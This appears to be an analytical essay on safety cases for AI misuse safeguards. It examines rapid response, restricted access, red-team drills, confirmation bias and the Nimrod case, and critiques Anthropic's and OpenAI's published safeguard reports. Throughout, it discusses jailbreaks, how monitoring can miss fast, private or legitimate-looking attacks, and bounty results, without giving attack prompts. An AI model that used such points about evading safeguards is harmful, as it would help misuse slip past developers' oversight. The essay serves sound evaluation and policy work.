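Some harms happen too quickly for rapid response to prevent. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms out of their safety case. Even an attack that takes many exchanges can be fast, because software can send them quickly. Suppose an attack takes 60 exchanges, monitoring raises an alarm after 20, and a human reviewer takes a day to act on it. A person who sends two messages a day will have had 22 answers by the time the reviewer blocks the account, but a program that sends one a minute will have finished the attack within the hour. For harms like this, the developer needs safeguards that withstand the attack or a block that is automatic.

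An attacker may also keep a jailbreak private. Bounties and searches of public forums can't find a jailbreak that its owner never shares or sells, so the developer can look for it only in its own logs. Peng and colleagues think monitoring works best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of the malicious ones, since the developer can then learn from the first group how to stop the second. A private jailbreak does less damage than a public one because it helps only the person who has it. In the invented example, it would raise one persistent novice's chance of success from 2.5% to 5%, while a public one would do this for every persistent novice. But the developer may never find out about a private jailbreak, so its average response time doesn't cover such cases.

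Misuse can also look like legitimate work. According to Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, professional security testers imitate attackers, and the difference between them is who is doing the work and with whose permission. The text of a conversation may not reveal either. If one in 10,000 conversations about security is part of a real attack, a monitor that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate conversations will produce about 100 false alerts for every real one. Reviewers who have to work through the false alerts will be slow to reach the real one.

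Ming and colleagues found a related problem with harmful requests in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard, which they tested for comparison, updates itself when a message looks unusual, but two new kinds of misinformation read like normal text and never triggered an update. Sangfor mostly learns of these gaps from its customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling.

The argument fails almost completely for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, take the copies back, or make anyone install a patch. If it released a safer version, an attacker would keep the old one. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a model that the developer had kept on its own computers. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to argue that the model can't help with the harm in question, that nobody can remove its safeguards,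 or that society could withstand the misuse.

### Restricting who gets the model

When a developer can't promise to respond in time, it can offer a model's dangerous abilities only to selected users. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos 5. After the suspension, it restored access for US organisations that the government had approved, and it is working with the government to extend access to other partners. OpenAI similarly limits the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

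When a developer restricts access, it can claim that few or no users are dangerous instead of claiming that its safeguards will stop those who are. If one person in a million would attempt a serious attack, a public service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a programme with 5,000 users would probably have none. But the people who apply for a powerful hacking tool are not a random sample of the public. If one applicant in 1,000 had bad intentions and the checks caught none of them, the programme would admit about five.

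Selecting users also makes monitoring easier. A developer that knows its users can ask a hospital's security team whether it authorised a test, which resolves cases that can't be judged from the text alone. Anthropic says it blocks high-risk security work on Fable 5 because it lacks such controls on access, and it expects to keep doing so until it can limit access to "known good actors".

The developer still has to support the claim that it has selected the right people and that nobody else can use their accounts. An approved organisation may have thousands of employees, any of whom could misuse the model or lose a password. A group linked to China was reportedly suspected of having gained access to Mythos, which would be this kind of failure if true. A developer could check for such failures by hiring testers to apply under false identities or try to take over an approved user's account,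 and publish how often they succeed.

Restricted access has a cost that rapid response avoids, because defenders whom the developer hasn't selected go without the model.

### Drills and measurements

A developer that relies on rapid response still has the burden of proof, but for different claims. It might claim that it detects at least 95% of misuse campaigns within three days and stops them within another four, rather than that no attacker will find a universal jailbreak within a given budget. Claims about response are easier to test because the developer can stage a failure as often as it likes, but can't produce an unknown jailbreak on demand.

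Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in drills before release. To measure detection, a developer could have testers run campaigns with working jailbreaks on the live service without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff detected each of 59 campaigns within three days, the developer could claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If they missed one, the developer would need 93 campaigns to make the same claim. The campaigns should include jailbreaks that the staff have never seen, requests that look like legitimate work, and attackers who spread their requests over several accounts, because otherwise the result would cover only the easy cases.

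A developer that reports response times should measure them from the first harmful answer, since measuring from when someone files a report leaves out the period when nobody knew. It should also publish the slowest responses along with the average. If nine responses take a day and the tenth takes 60 days, the average is about a week, but an attacker who needs a month would have succeeded in the tenth case.

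The developer should have new testers attack each patch and should also rehearse withdrawing access, including the decision to do so. An exercise could give executives an ambiguous report on a Friday evening and measure how long they take to decide.

Outsiders could collect some of these figures across companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive jailbreak reports, pass them to every affected developer, and publish how long each takes to fix them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government set up its own process for receiving reports, judging their severity and deciding how to respond. Either would give a reviewer response times that the developer had not chosen to publish. But these reports wouldn't show how long a developer takes to notice a jailbreak that nobody reports, and measuring that would still require the secret drills.

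Experts have to estimate how long a real attacker needs to cause harm, because no drill can measure it. They base the estimate on tests of the unguarded model and on what they know about the steps involved. The developer should compare its slowest responses with the fastest attack the experts consider plausible, and it has to repeat the comparison for every new model. If a more capable model shortens an attack from three months to three weeks, a response that takes one month is no longer fast enough.

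## Checking a case the developer wrote

A developer that runs drills and hires red teams also decides which results go into its safety case. It wants approval for a release, and people who want a conclusion tend to gather evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. This is called *confirmation bias*, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and two go badly. Its staff examine those two closely, find a flaw in each and discard both tests. They don't look for flaws in the other 18 because those came out as expected. The safety case then reports 18 successes in 18 valid tests, and an outsider can't tell how many would have passed the same scrutiny.

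### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for this type of aircraft about 18 months earlier.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer might make the same mistake by treating a year without a known case of misuse as proof of safety.

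Haddon-Cave (2017) gave more detail in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base could have pointed to evidence of the danger, because the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. But they had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew about it.

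Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the right process, not whether the argument was correct. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint about auditors to an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London.

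He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with help from the people who operate the equipment. He meant the new name to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Writing cases in-house wouldn't help much with AI, because AI developers already do so, and the staff who know the safeguards best work for the company that wants the release.

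### Is the format to blame?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people writing such an argument look for support and tend to ignore whatever contradicts it. She prefers rules that tell a company which analyses to carry out. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that a company following a required process avoids this bias because it doesn't select what to show the regulator. Another participant summarised her further worry that regulators who read a safety case adopt its author's way of thinking when they should be challenging it.

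White (2014), a defender who has written safety cases, asks in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* whether anyone would start one without expecting the system to be safe, and whether that expectation is a bias. The expectation is harmless by itself, but it becomes a bias when the author examines bad results more closely than good ones.

Ladkin (2014) asked on the same list as Leveson why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". In the United States, many of those engineers work for the manufacturer. But after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement.

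Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases more carefully. They reject some of the criticism because it assumes that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce an unbiased safety case. Haddon-Cave criticises safety cases but still calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

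Leveson's alternative works only if the regulator knows which analyses would reveal the danger. Nobody has a list of those analyses for AI safeguards, and other industries adopted safety cases because companies had followed all the rules without examining their own plants. But a regulator could adopt one part of her proposal and still let developers write the argument. To stop them from choosing the evidence, it could require them to register each red-team campaign before it starts and report the result of every one, including any they abandon or consider flawed.

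### Looking for reasons the claim is false

Safety engineers have also tried to build the search for contrary evidence into the case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that authors list the reasons to doubt each claim and then try to eliminate them. They call these reasons *defeaters* and distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound.

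Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters part of *Assurance 2.0*, the framework behind the confidence calculations by Barrett and colleagues. Authors keep each defeater in the case along with the reasons for dismissing it, so a reviewer can see which doubts they considered. They aim for an argument so thorough that nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. They must record any doubt they can't eliminate and justify accepting it.

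We can try the method on a claim that most safeguard cases need: "the red team was more capable than the attackers we expect". In the earlier example of the invented company, 20 red teamers worked for 1,000 hours, and the expected attacker has an undergraduate science education, $30,000 and six months.

| Defeater | Kind | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| D1: Some people who fit the attacker's description are better at jailbreaking than the red team | Rebutting | Recruit people who fit the description and have both groups attack an older model |
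| D2: An attacker can spend the $30,000 on a specialist | Rebutting | Spend $30,000 on a specialist |
| D3: The red teamers' CVs exaggerate their skill | Undermining | See how many known weaknesses they find in a test system |
| D4: The red teamers overstated their hours | Undermining | Compare their reports with the system's logs |
| D5: The red teamers were able but didn't try hard | Undercutting | Offer a random half of them a much larger reward and compare results |
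| D6: The average red teamer beats the average attacker, but the best of 1,000 attackers beats the whole team | Undercutting | Estimate the number of attackers, or limit the claim to one attacker |

Suppose 15 of the 20 red teamers break the older model within 30 hours, and only two of 20 recruits do. That is much better evidence of the team's skill than CVs, because a weak team could have impressive CVs but would be unlikely to produce 15 successes. However, skill against the old safeguards may not carry over to the new ones, and the company should add this defeater to the list.

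Suppose the company eliminates D1, D3, D4 and D5, but the specialist in D2 finds a universal jailbreak in three weeks. Goodenough and his co-authors would report confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the total, here four of six. But the specialist has shown that the claim is false as written, so this score doesn't mean the claim is 67% likely to be true. The company can strengthen the safeguards, or it can narrow the claim to attackers who work without paid help and explain who will stop the others.

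A company that writes its own list of defeaters can still leave out the ones it least wants to investigate, or pad the list with easy ones. A red team, a rival company or a regulator should therefore be able to add defeaters that the company has to answer.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections is a useful case because it argues explicitly that the safeguards are sufficient and admits several weaknesses. The table lists what Anthropic published.

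| | What the report states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with basic technical training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months | Which weapons and which steps the company considered |
| Budget | The most successful testers in the public demonstration needed about 50 hours on average | How much time, money and skill the expected attacker has |
| Testing | Human attacks on earlier classifiers; automated tests, a bounty and other red teaming before release | How many people tested the release version, for how long, and how many jailbreaks they found |
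| Confidence | Good, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten | How the company arrived at this estimate |
| Residual risk | Six other routes to sustained help, all judged unlikely; weaker protection when an attacker needs only a little help | A probability for any of them |

The classifiers in Anthropic's public demonstration differed from the ones it deployed with Opus 4, a gap in the testing evidence that the company partly acknowledges. The demonstration classifiers blocked questions about chemical weapons, while Anthropic says the deployed ones initially covered only biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and set to block fewer legitimate questions, so they could have been easier to defeat. As a check, Anthropic tested the release candidate and an earlier system on jailbreaks that had worked in its first bounty.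 The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them and the earlier system 93.1%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers weren't worse against old jailbreaks, but people attacking them would have looked for new ones.

The 50-hour figure also offers limited reassurance, because an attacker could work for weeks or months. It comes from the four participants who got through all eight questions, each of whom needed at least 33 hours. The case therefore depends on attackers being less skilled than those four, or on Anthropic noticing and blocking jailbreaks before they help the attackers much.

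For the second of these, Anthropic cites a test of its patching. It used jailbreak attempts from its first bounty, generating variations of the earlier half and training a classifier on them. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions (21.5%, up from 17.9%, on one set). But the test began with jailbreaks Anthropic already had, so it doesn't show how quickly the company would discover one that people were using.

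Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to rely on a private jailbreak for long, because bounty participants or others would probably find it too. That is plausible if only a few jailbreaks exist and everyone finds the same ones, but if hundreds exist, other people will keep finding different ones and the attacker's could stay private.

### Where the supporting evidence is weakest

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the answers worse. In the demonstration, answers from successful jailbreaks scored on average about 31% lower for detail than an unguarded model's. The company notes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains much of the difference. The report describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbroken answers scored higher on one of the eight questions, at 4.8 against 4.4.

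The other evidence was a trial with 24 novices in three groups of eight. Each group had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus, using an unguarded model, a guarded model with a jailbreak, or only internet search. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the unguarded group did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, a moderate benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone unnoticed. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned readers not to assume that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

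A year later, Anthropic's own researchers advised against relying on such losses. A reviewer reassessing the 2025 report for a newer model would therefore have to remove this part of the argument and check whether the rest was enough.

The estimate of one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year, is the closest the report comes to a number for risk. Whether this is a "significant obstacle" depends on how much an attacker can do on those days. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use only three a day, the limit that experts assumed in the example by Clymer and colleagues. The novice then needs 20 days with a working jailbreak, which would take about 100 days if one is available every fifth day and about 200 if one is available every tenth day. A novice with six months would therefore finish at one end of Anthropic's range but not at the other.

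The six other routes include buying a jailbreak, misusing a trusted customer's account and stealing the model's weights. Even if each route is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one will can still be high. If each had a 10% chance of giving an attacker sustained help, and the six were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47% (1 − 0.9^6).

Anthropic's policy also required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. In the report, Anthropic lists what it will monitor, promises corrective action within 30 days of a meaningful change, and describes possible responses to "excessive public exploits". It doesn't say how many would be excessive, and it presents the responses as examples rather than commitments. Anthropic could have turned its estimate into a test by promising to restrict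 the model if good public jailbreaks were available on more than 20% of days in any three-month period.

### A more recent system card

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has some of the same gaps. It gives no figure for the attacker's budget or the length of each round of outside testing. Its 0% success rate covers a single jailbreak, and OpenAI concedes that others probably exist.

But the testing evidence is better in one respect, because it includes the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks, which hurt OpenAI's case. Readers of the card therefore learn more about how the safeguards fail than readers of Anthropic's 2025 report, which mentions only "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks.

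*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at York, warns that safety cases for advanced AI could become "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made. The researchers see Greenblatt's objection to safety cases as a similar complaint, because they think a safety case is for collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

In its two reports, Anthropic says it is not claiming "total assurance", expects to find new weaknesses and will reassess its argument at least once a year. This answers the objection that a safety case is never revisited once written, provided the company publishes what each reassessment changed. Confirmation bias remains a problem because the company is reassessing its own argument.

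### Scrutiny and secrecy

An outsider trying to check the case more thoroughly than Anthropic's own staff would soon run into redactions. The company's policy calls for a compelling case that it has mapped out the threats, but the public report states only that the details are "internal only". Anthropic says it withholds them to avoid making misuse more likely. This is a real concern, because a ranked list of the most dangerous questions would show an attacker what to ask. But it leaves the public with only the company's word that it hasn't overlooked an easier path to a weapon. If it has, the report's conclusion could be wrong even if every test in it is sound.

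Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is also redacted, partly to keep attackers from learning about current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the company's oversight trust receive the full text. If Anthropic can trust all its full-time employees with it, showing it to a few vetted outsiders would add little risk.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a compromise. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested eight openly available models and found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. It divides its evidence into two parts:

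- The public gets each model's overall results, average results for each type of harm and each type of attack, the scoring rules, and the measured error rates of the automatic grader.
- Authorised auditors and researchers can see the rest under controlled conditions, including the attack prompts, the models' responses, the code, the human reviewers' labels and the grader's settings.

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the prompts. Attackers could reuse them, and developers could train their models on them, so that the models score well without being more secure. Because publication can't be undone, the consortium judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm.

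MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular harms, partly because the grader still makes too many mistakes and MLCommons decided not to publish such sensitive results without margins of error. This means organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation do not receive results that child-safety experts had told MLCommons would be useful to them.

The arrangement works only if somebody uses the access. So far, Maple and colleagues report a review of the attack code by one of the consortium's member organisations. That member may be competent, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a reviewer with no stake in the benchmark.

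### Letting reviewers in

AI developers could adopt the same division for safety cases. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included rules for external review of its Risk Reports, covering how to select reviewers and what access they get. The first laws to require audits of automated systems dealt with other risks. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union requires very large online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits.

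In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Unlike an auditor who receives a finished document, an evaluator who is present while the tests run can see the two bad results before anyone discards them. But someone who works beside the developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, the problem Leveson saw with regulators.

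The terms of access could reduce that danger. Evaluators could write their own list of defeaters before they read the developer's argument, and choose some of the tests. Somebody other than the developer could select the evaluators and decide when they leave. The evaluators would also need the right to publish a verdict that the company can't edit, except to remove details that would help an attacker. The verdict could say, for instance, that they read the full threat model, found two untested paths to harm, and consider one of them serious. This would let a regulator know that the case was incomplete while telling an attacker very little.
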